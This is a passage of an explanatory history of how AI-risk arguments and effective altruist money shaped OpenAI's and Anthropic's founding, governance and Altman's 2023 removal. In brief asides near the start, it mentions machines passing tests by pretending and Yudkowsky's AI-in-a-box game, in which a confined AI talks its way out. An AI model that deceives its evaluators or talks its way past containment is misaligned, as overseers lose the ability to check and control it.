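The two missing steps are the ones that count most against starting another AI laboratory. If competition makes everyone careless, a new competitor makes things worse, even if it has good intentions. If a machine can pass its tests by pretending, good intentions also offer less protection than they appear to. Altman may have left these steps out of his post because it was short and meant for general readers, but he also left them out of his emails proposing the laboratory.

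Some of Altman's reasons had nothing to do with Bostrom. He recalled from his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often met their targets in ways nobody had predicted. He also suggested that we see no aliens because biological intelligence always builds machines that destroy it. He doubted that isolating a machine would work, and referred readers to the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments". Yudkowsky devised these games in 2002, and in them he played a confined AI and tried to talk a volunteer into letting him out. But by 2015 Altman could have read about them in many places besides Yudkowsky's own writing.

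At the end of the second post, Altman thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, a future founder of Anthropic, for reading drafts. He singled out Amodei for particular thanks. It is *documented* that Bostrom and his circle supplied the arguments and vocabulary of these posts, because Altman acknowledged the book at the time and several of its arguments reappear in them. It is only *probable* that Altman came to fear AI because of the book. He had not expressed the fear in February 2014 and had it by February 2015, but Amodei, Musk or the others could have influenced him as much as Bostrom did during that year.

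### From regulation to a laboratory

Fear of AI at first led people in this group to call for research and regulation, not to start a company. The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, where Tegmark heard Sutton defend succession, brought AI researchers together with people who worried about superintelligence, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky. An open letter from the conference called for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and Musk soon gave the organiser, the Future of Life Institute, $10 million to fund it. By July the organiser had chosen 37 projects, one of them at Yudkowsky's institute. Meanwhile, Altman was asking for regulation.

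On 25 May 2015, less than three months after his second post, Altman emailed Musk with another plan, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He said he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

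Altman's question about whether AI could be stopped is the best evidence that fear played a part, because people don't normally ask that about a technology unless they think it might be terrible. But fear alone doesn't explain the decision to found OpenAI. Altman also had to believe that AI was inevitable, as Vernor Vinge had argued in 1993, and that Google was the wrong company to build it. A person who shared the fear but not those beliefs could have gone on campaigning for regulation.

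In June, Altman proposed to Musk that the group create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. Altman also suggested holding back a letter in favour of regulation, which he and Musk had been discussing, until the project was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

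Greg Brockman, who became the laboratory's chief technology officer, was leaving the payments company Stripe. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded in 2026, he remembered a weekly group that discussed "very cool thought experiments" about AI safety that members had found online. He did not name LessWrong or any author, though people sometimes say that he ran a LessWrong reading group at Stripe. He gave several other reasons for his interest. As a beginner at programming, he had read Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to teach a machine as one teaches a child. After 2012 he kept seeing news about deep learning, and found that his smartest college friends were working on it. He also wanted to start a company. Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, sent him to Altman for advice, apparently hoping that Altman would persuade him to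 stay.

Writings on AI risk *probably* influenced Brockman. He was reading them before he joined, and he says they made him want to help AI go "slightly better", but he said so eleven years later, as president of a company that wants a reputation for safety. In an earlier blog post about his job, he wrote that the idea of OpenAI took shape at a dinner in August 2015, where Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision of building safe AI". If so, the two co-chairs had settled on the purpose before most of the others joined.

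### Why make it open?

Musk and Altman announced OpenAI on 11 December and promised to share its work. Six days later the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex was popular with rationalists, objected that the danger of AI was not a reason to share the work. *Should AI Be Open?* imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test a powerful AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most able researchers will join him and give him a lead. If he publishes what he learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

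Alexander's argument depends on how quickly AI improves and how hard it is to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, many people will have AIs of similar strength, and sharing stops any one company from becoming too powerful. If progress is sudden, the period when everyone has a useful AI of their own is very short. If control is hard, it doesn't much matter who owns the AI, since nobody can control it. Alexander thought a monopoly was a much smaller danger than extinction, because governments have experience of breaking up monopolies. He was puzzled that people who had evidently read Bostrom would choose openness, and wondered if they were acting out of desperation.

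Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that most people are good and together hold back the few who aren't, and that many AIs would similarly keep a bad actor's AI in check. Musk told Levy that he also preferred many AIs to a few, especially if each served as an extension of somebody's will. Both answers assume that the AIs will do what their users want and that none will suddenly pull far ahead of the rest. Bostrom had argued in his book against relying on either assumption. In a 2017 paper, he took a more mixed view of openness, finding it mostly beneficial in the short run but likely to tighten the race as advanced AI came near.

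In private, the founders had never planned to publish everything. Altman mentioned a continuing discussion of what to release in his June email to Musk, and in November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded his colleagues a link to Alexander's post that somebody had sent him. Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to lead the research, answered within the hour. He agreed that if takeoff were sudden and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing would help the unscrupulous. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

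Sutskever's email shows that the founders knew the objection and accepted much of it within a month of the launch. The emails of June and November *contradict* the claim that Alexander gave them the idea of holding research back. Sutskever's email also shows that they wanted openness to help with hiring, a reason they didn't stress in public. They *probably* used the safety argument to justify this openness, though Altman's description of a distributed future as the safest suggests that he believed the argument too. Openness later had commercial uses as well. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email in which Altman told the board that releasing a small model would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new rivals to raise money.

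### Was Yudkowsky "critical"?

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Yudkowsky was by then saying that companies like OpenAI would probably kill everyone. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reads the post as a jab at a critic, and quotes Yudkowsky saying two months earlier that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met.

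Altman might have written that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI to tease an opponent, whether or not it was true, so his post is weak evidence. It still deserves some weight, because Altman was there when the founders made the decision and the part about DeepMind is largely right. He didn't say how Yudkowsky had been critical, but there are several possibilities. Altman had read Bostrom, who drew on Yudkowsky. Brockman's reading group may have read Yudkowsky directly. Musk's wish for a counterweight to DeepMind also owed something to Yudkowsky, whose circle had helped DeepMind's founders reach their first big investor.

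Yudkowsky's name does not appear in the published emails from 2015. Lawyers and OpenAI selected those emails for a dispute about money and control, so his absence is weak evidence against his influence. The claim that his ideas influenced the founders, mostly through other people, is *probable*. The stronger claim that he was critical to their decision is *resemblance only*, because only Altman's post supports it.

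### Google, talent and a large project

Rivalry with Google could explain much of this without any fear of extinction. Musk had quarrelled with Larry Page over whether machines might replace people, and he had failed to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said that Musk's ultimate concern was beating Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Musk testified that Google had the money, the computers and the talent, and that there was "no counterbalance". In February 2016 he wrote to colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

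That sounds more like fear of a dictator than ordinary business competition, but it isn't quite Bostrom's fear either. Musk was complaining that the wrong people would control the machine, whereas Bostrom worried mainly that nobody would. A new laboratory can reduce the danger of one company having all the power, but it doesn't make machines easier to control unless its researchers also work out how to do that. Both the draft and the published version of the launch announcement had a line about who should get to use AI. The draft, which Altman wrote and emailed to Musk in December 2015, said AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few", and the published version said it should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

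The journalist Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI* (2025), thinks the mission was largely a recruiting device. She told Democracy Now! that Altman couldn't outspend Google or get there first, so he needed something else to attract researchers and public goodwill. The emails partly support her. Musk wrote that "the whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. On launch day, as DeepMind prepared large counteroffers, Altman reported that his new staff felt great because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. He still proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

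Hao's explanation is hard to reconcile with the dates, since Altman published his fears about AI three months before he proposed the laboratory. His private emails are only limited evidence that he was sincere, because he was writing to Musk, a rich man known to fear AI, and may have been pitching to him. In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman of exploiting that fear.

Altman was also looking for something big to do. Before he said anything about extinction, he had called AGI potentially the biggest development in technology ever, and he was moving Y Combinator towards ambitious scientific projects. Peter Thiel had argued for years that progress outside computing had stalled and that investors should back bolder work. Thiel was close to Altman, was "very involved" at Y Combinator by June 2015 according to Altman's email, and was among OpenAI's announced backers. But Altman didn't mention stagnation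 when he proposed the laboratory, so the claim that Thiel's argument led to OpenAI is *resemblance only*. In 2017 Altman's co-founders asked him whether AGI was really his main motive. According to California Insider, he explained at the trial that he had been thinking of running for governor when they asked.

Musk and Altman had both expressed fear of AI before OpenAI existed, so the claim that the founders invented the fear afterwards to dignify a commercial project is *contradicted*, at least for those two. It is *probable* that the fear helped Altman justify work he already found exciting, since the argument that somebody would build AGI anyway let him treat building it as a precaution.

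### What the trial settled

By 2017 the founders were fighting over who would control OpenAI. OpenAI says that Musk wanted majority equity and full control, and left when he couldn't get them. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Fortune, 2026). In an email from that time, listed by Tech Emails, Sutskever told Musk that the founders shared his concern that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", and objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator instead. Altman testified that they had started OpenAI partly because no one person should control AGI. This fits his June 2015 proposal for a board of five, but it was also convenient for him to say in court.

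This struggle in 2017 is weak evidence of why people founded OpenAI in 2015, though some conclude from it that OpenAI was about power from the beginning. Power may have been somebody's private motive. But by 2017 they had more to quarrel about than in 2015, because they had realised that the work would need far more money than donors were giving.

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Much of the argument was about when the three-year time limit began. Daily Journal reports that Musk dated the breach,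 or at least his knowledge of it, to Microsoft's 2023 investment, which removed the cap on OpenAI's profits.

The jury therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether its founders had believed in it. Savitt said afterwards that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", but their finding was only about a deadline. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also didn't reach OpenAI's claim that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff. For the history of ideas, the 2015 emails are better evidence than the testimony, which came from people with a great deal to lose. Brockman, for example, told the court that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion.

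### Did the warnings speed AI up?

Altman's joke crediting Yudkowsky contains a serious claim, that people who warned about AI made it arrive sooner. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He has written on Twitter that OpenAI's launch destroyed the beginnings of a spirit of cooperation by making the question who would own the technology, and he blames Musk for that.

The claim is true only if the warnings helped bring about OpenAI and OpenAI made AI advance faster than it otherwise would have. Fear of AI is documented as one of the reasons for founding OpenAI, because Altman raised the question of stopping AI in the email that proposed the project. But no document can show that he and Musk would have done nothing without that fear.

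The second is harder to judge. Sutskever and his colleagues would mostly have worked on AI somewhere else, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. But OpenAI was unusually willing to spend heavily on making these models larger, and its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led Google and others to rush out competing products. The fear also sometimes slowed OpenAI down. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because of worries about misuse.

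The warnings probably hastened AI by helping to create a second well-funded laboratory, which its founders meant as a rival to the first. There is no good evidence that Yudkowsky did more to hasten AI than anyone else, and there is a much stronger case that the researchers who made deep learning work did the most.

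## How did effective altruists' money and people enter the AI companies?

In March 2017, fifteen months after its launch, OpenAI accepted a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grant gave Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a seat on OpenAI's board. In its public explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Karnofsky has since described the seat as a way to help with governance at a crucial early time.

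OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but the company later said that its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. By those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied roughly a fifth of the donations.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married later that year, according to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026), which also describes an effective altruist group house. Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018.

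People this close could all influence one another, but Karnofsky's change of mind is the easiest to date. In 2012 he declined to recommend Yudkowsky's institute to donors. In a 2016 essay, "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About", he wrote that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously and thought better of effective altruists and their ideas. Amodei was already advising him by then, and the grant to OpenAI came after he had changed his mind. The claim that effective altruists and their allies in AI research persuaded Karnofsky is *documented*, because his earlier view is on record and he acknowledged the change at the time.

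### Who paid for Anthropic?

The Amodeis left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that they left partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial and giving less weight to safety research. Dario Amodei has denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason. He says he and people he trusted wanted to pursue their own vision of how to build AI.

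Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million in its first funding round. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other named investors were Moskovitz, James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit with roots in effective altruism. Schmidt is not an effective altruist. The announcement didn't list the amount each investor put in.

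Tallinn had been investing in AI companies because he was afraid of AI. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he was a sceptic until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. Tallinn met Dario Amodei through Yudkowsky's institute and later saw him regularly at OpenAI, where Tallinn offered to fund safety research but never did. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said of his strategy.

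According to Semafor, Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) instead reports that Amodei approached Tallinn while looking for investors. Who contacted whom matters little to the question of influence, since the two men had known each other for years and already shared a worry about AI safety. Tallinn had doubts about the investment. He thought a company focused on safety was good, but also that "this is proliferation", because one more competitor might speed everyone up.

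He argued for Luke Muehlhauser to join Anthropic's board rather than take a seat himself. Muehlhauser, who had run Yudkowsky's institute before joining Open Philanthropy, sat on the board until 2024.

In April 2022, when it had about 40 staff, Anthropic announced a much bigger second round of $580 million, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, as did Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Bankman-Fried was then the best-known effective altruist in business. He had gone into finance to give his earnings away, and he was spending heavily on projects to reduce the danger from AI.

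FTX and its sister company Alameda paid about $500 million for roughly 8 per cent of Anthropic. That money was 71 per cent of what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. Bitcoinist dates the purchase to 2021, but the round's announcement refers to 2021 as a past year. Amodei has said that Bankman-Fried seemed to care about safety but raised enough red flags that Amodei gave him non-voting shares and kept him off the board.

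FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing its customers' money. The administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 to help repay those customers. The first of two sales raised $884 million, the figure Mathews and Goldman give for the proceeds. Bitcoinist reports that the remaining 15 million shares raised another $452 million, for a total of about $1.34 billion.

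| Giver | Recipient and year | Amount | What came with it | What became of it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million over three years | A board seat for Karnofsky | It was a grant, so there was no stake. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 | Open Philanthropy's grant page; Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* |
| Tallinn | Anthropic, 2021 and 2022 | Undisclosed parts of $124 million and $580 million | A say in who joined the board | The stake made him a billionaire | Anthropic; Forbes.kz |
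| Moskovitz | Anthropic, 2021 | Undisclosed part of $124 million | No known seat | He and Tuna moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns | Anthropic; Coacci |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Anthropic, 2021 and 2022 | Undisclosed parts of both rounds | No known seat | Not public | Anthropic |
| FTX and Alameda | Anthropic, 2022 | About $500 million | Shares without votes | The administrators sold them in 2024 for about $1.34 billion | Anthropic; Bitcoinist |

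It is *documented* that effective altruists' money helped to create Anthropic. Amodei could probably have raised money elsewhere, though perhaps less of it and with more pressure to sell something. The founders had helped to build GPT-3, then the most impressive language model in the world, and Google invested $300 million within a year of the FTX round. But in 2021 Anthropic had no product, and Amodei told investors to expect it to concentrate on research for the time being. Investors who shared his fears had more reason than most to accept that.

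The money bought little lasting control. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by its stock market flotation in November 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so the first two rounds made up about half of one per cent of the total. In 2023, Tallinn complained that Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded would not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions.

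### Were the founders already convinced?

Dario Amodei was interested in effective charity before effective altruism had a name. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, recalls that when both were doctoral students, they shared a car to a fellowship event and discussed which charitable causes could do the most good. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, quotes Kaplan's joke that they had "so much largesse" to distribute. Kaplan finished his doctorate in 2009, two years before the movement took its name. He told the story in 2025, more than a decade later, but it doesn't obviously flatter Anthropic, which was by then playing down its connection with the movement.

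Amodei's concern about AI safety also came before the investments. In 2016, while at Google, he was a lead author on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about ordinary ways a machine learning system can go wrong. One example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective gives it no reason to avoid doing so. The paper treats accidents as an engineering problem and contains little about extinction. The claim that effective altruist investors gave Amodei his concern about safety is therefore *contradicted*.

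It is more plausible that the movement helped shape how Anthropic's founders thought about the danger and responded to it. Vox calls the company's outlook "heavily informed" by effective altruism. Amodei pledged to give away part of his income through Giving What We Can, an effective altruist charity, and lived with one of the movement's leading figures while he was working on AI safety. This influence is *probable* because the contact was close and early. But Amodei might well have reached the same views through his research, and the contact may have come about because people who already want to do the most good tend to find one another.

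The ties extended to Anthropic's governance. In 2023 Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. But Mowshowitz concludes from the company's flotation documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The first five trustees included Christiano; Zach Robinson, who was running an umbrella organisation for effective altruist projects; and Kanika Bahl, the head of Evidence Action, a charity to which Moskovitz and Tuna have given $200 million.

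### From a stipend to a laboratory

Funders can spread an idea without persuading anyone influential, by paying people to work on it full time, training curious students, and supporting meetings where those students get to know possible employers. When a company later hires for AI safety work, most of the qualified applicants will have come through the same few programmes. Frickel and Gross thought a new intellectual movement needs jobs and meeting places like these.

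MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, shows how this works. It began at Stanford in late 2021 with one mentor, Evan Hubinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute and later moved to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy became one of its main funders. Applicants compete to work with a particular mentor, often a researcher at one of the big AI companies. Those admitted receive a stipend and computing power for about ten weeks, and the most promising can stay for several more months. By the end, a scholar may have written a paper with someone who can recommend them for a job.

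In 2025 MATS reported what 242 of its 292 earlier scholars were doing, based on their online profiles. About 80 per cent were working on AI safety, and 27 per cent of those, or a little over a fifth of all the scholars traced, worked at companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. About 10 per cent were working on making AI more capable, which wasn't what the funders were paying for. Anthropic now runs a similar fellowship and says that more than 40 per cent of its first group later joined the company full time.

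These numbers are evidence that people reach AI companies through MATS, but they are poor evidence that the program changes people's minds. Applicants already want to work on AI safety, and mentors pick the ones who know the most about it. Some would have joined an AI lab anyway. A better test would compare scholars who were narrowly accepted with applicants who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups should have started with similar beliefs and abilities. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. People are more likely to change their minds in student reading groups and introductory courses, some of which Open Philanthropy also funds, but these also attract people who are already curious about the subject.

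In "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this community's online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A forum discussion can become a research topic, a funder can offer a prize for work on it, and the winners can become the experts whom newcomers read. Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon give those newcomers a reason to change careers.

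The study describes well how a belief can get staff and money, and it helps explain why so many people in the field use the same words. But it has no comparison group, so it can't show what members would have believed without the forums and prizes. Its authors are also critical of the community. Similar habits are common in other fields. Cancer researchers, for example, read one another's work, train their successors and apply to the same funders, so these habits don't show that a community's beliefs are wrong.

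Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about safety concepts and common objections to them, which gives some idea of how far the arguments have spread outside the community. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's point about survival and resources. The experts who were least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps reading the arguments made people worry, but people who were already worried would also have been more likely to read them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

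The funding also reaches some of the journalists who cover these subjects. Vox discloses that its Future Perfect section gets some of its money from a foundation whose main funder was an early investor in Anthropic. It says the foundation has no say in what Vox publishes.

### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Many people blamed effective altruism. If they were right, the movement had influenced OpenAI's leadership through its ideas as well as its money.

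The board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, so the other four all had to agree. Two of those four had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and now worked at a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had started with $55 million. She had joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had served on the board of a charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the head of the website Quora, Adam D'Angelo, were not known as effective altruists.

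The board said it fired Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, which left room for other theories. Toner had recently quarrelled with Altman over a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. That weekend the directors also approached Dario Amodei about taking over OpenAI and merging it with Anthropic, and he declined. A board that suddenly needed a chief executive would have had good reason to call the man who used to lead the company's research, even though doing so looks suspicious.

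Sworn testimony has since supported the stated reason. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati said Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Murati also testified that by the autumn of 2023 Altman had "not always" been candid with her.

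Murati now runs a rival company, so she isn't a neutral witness. But she and Sutskever were senior insiders with no known allegiance to effective altruism, and they described the same behaviour. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board also concluded in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. A weakness of the review is that OpenAI, which commissioned it, had already taken Altman back.

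The claim that effective altruism caused the dismissal is *resemblance only*. But it is *documented* that the movement had given OpenAI a director through its 2017 grant, and *probable* that the connection helped Toner to succeed him. The two explanations also overlap a little, because the false statement that Murati described was about a safety review, and a director who thinks AI could kill everyone has more reason than most to object to being misled about a safety review.

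Shortly before Altman was dismissed, Peter Thiel warned him over dinner that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company", according to Keach Hagey. The dismissal seemed to bear out the warning, but more than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. He returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

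The limited staff support for the directors is only weak evidence against Thiel's claim that Yudkowsky had programmed half the staff, because signing the letter wasn't a reliable sign of what anyone thought about extinction. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's departure put that deal at risk. They were also under pressure from colleagues who had signed. Sutskever signed too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman and was leading a team devoted to controlling superintelligence. OpenAI did employ people who had come to AI through Yudkowsky's writing, but there is no evidence that they made up close to half the company or played a part in what the board did, so Thiel's claim is *resemblance only*.

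### "Effective altruist" as an insult

After FTX collapsed, few people in the industry wanted to be called effective altruists. InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei now says he isn't one. In 2023 he told the podcast Hard Fork that he shared a number of the movement's ideas but didn't like sorting people into tribes. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the label and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term".

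Two months before that interview, Anthropic had hired her husband, Karnofsky. Mathews and Goldman found that the company hadn't announced the hire, and that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the dangers of more powerful models. He was well qualified, having spent years writing about how to manage those dangers. The founders may honestly have stopped thinking of themselves as members of a movement. But the relationships continued after they dropped the label, so its absence is a poor guide to how much the movement's ideas still matter inside the company.

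Anthropic's opponents still use the effective altruist label against it. In February 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. Amodei said he objected to spying on citizens and letting machines choose whom to kill. Many people who have never heard of effective altruism object to both, so the label does little to explain the refusal.

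Shultz (2026) writes in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that Anthropic's newly rich employees are open effective altruists, "hiding in plain sight", or at least curious about the movement. It is hard to see what an employee could say to rule out all three. Eduard Bernstein had the same problem when he denied that the Fabians had influenced him.

Some effective altruists have turned against Anthropic. Vox reports that some of them think it releases models recklessly fast. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

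The split comes just as money is starting to flow out of the AI companies rather than into them. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the flotation price, more than 25 times what Moskovitz and Tuna had given away by late 2025. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company described the pledge as voluntary and revocable in its own filing. It is also unclear how much would go to work on AI risk. But if even a small part does, people who got rich by building AI will be able to decide which critics of AI have enough funding to work full time.

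## How did Nick Land's accelerationism reach investors and founders?

By 2022 effective altruism was prominent enough to attract mockery, and a few pseudonymous Twitter users started a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, to make fun of the name. Within eighteen months Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had published a manifesto that took a phrase from Nick Land and listed him as a patron saint. Land, who had left academic life 25 years earlier, had predicted that nothing human would survive the process Andreessen was celebrating.

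Land supposedly influenced two Silicon Valley investors: Peter Thiel, through the politics Land shares with Curtis Yarvin, and Marc Andreessen, through effective accelerationism (e/acc). The evidence for his influence on Andreessen is much stronger, because in Thiel's case the most important borrowing was by Land from Thiel.

### "The Dark Enlightenment"

Land's 2012 essay *The Dark Enlightenment* begins by describing how libertarians lost faith in elections. He cites as a milestone an April 2009 online discussion in which Peter Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible."

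The essay's case against democracy comes largely from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who argues that a king has a reason to maintain his country because he owns it, while an elected politician controls it for only a few years and has a reason to take what he can before the next one arrives. Land adds that opponents will use anything a politician leaves behind against him. In Land's account, voters and politicians encourage each other to spend, and the long-term investment he identifies with civilisation dries up. He thinks libertarians can't vote their way out of this, because most voters gain from it, so they should stop arguing and look for an exit.

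Land's remedy is Yarvin's plan for running a state like a company, which Yarvin calls neocameralism. The first step would be to identify who really holds power in a country, including the officials, journalists and academics whom Yarvin calls the Cathedral. Each of these people would receive shares in the state in proportion to their power. The shareholders would elect a board, which would hire a chief executive to run the country at a profit. Residents would be customers with the right to leave but no vote. The plan relies heavily on that right, which a profitable state with armed border guards might not honour.

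Land still acknowledges Yarvin's influence. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, an interview conducted and published by the philosopher Vincent Lê, he compares Yarvin's notion of "sovereign property" with Marx's breakthroughs in economics. Sovereign property is property that its owner can defend without anybody's permission, as states do, whereas ordinary property exists because a state permits it. Land thinks libertarians have only described how markets would work without political interference, while Yarvin asked how capital could protect itself. It is *documented* that Yarvin gave Land his political programme, because the essay quotes him at length and Land has since confirmed its importance. The two men didn't meet until 2026, so the influence passed entirely through reading.

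There is also good evidence that Thiel and Yarvin know each other. Thiel's Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz both invested in Tlon, a software company that Yarvin co-founded in 2013. In emails that BuzzFeed News published in 2017, Yarvin told the right-wing writer Milo Yiannopoulos that he had been "coaching Thiel" and had watched the 2016 election at Thiel's house, though he may have been boasting. Thiel told The Atlantic in 2023 that he found Yarvin an interesting historian, but that putting Yarvin's ideas into practice would produce something like Xi Jinping's China or Vladimir Putin's Russia.

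Thiel's doubts about democracy also predate Yarvin's blog, which began in 2007. e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* discusses an essay, first presented at a conference in 2004, in which Thiel argued that the West's attachment to democracy and equality had left it exposed to terrorism. The article calls Thiel the king and Yarvin and Land his knights.

The claim that Land's essay turned Thiel against democracy is *contradicted*, because Land was quoting Thiel. The claim that Thiel's firm gave money to Yarvin's company is *documented*. The claim that Yarvin changed Thiel's mind is *resemblance only*, because Thiel had similar doubts before Yarvin started his blog and has publicly rejected Yarvin's remedy.

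Land sees the same struggle in AI, which otherwise has little to do with any of this. He told Lê that neoreactionaries had despaired because politics seemed to be destroying capitalism, and he named Thiel as one who felt this. He now thinks the despair was a bit overstated, given that capitalism has since produced large language models.

### A joke about effective altruism

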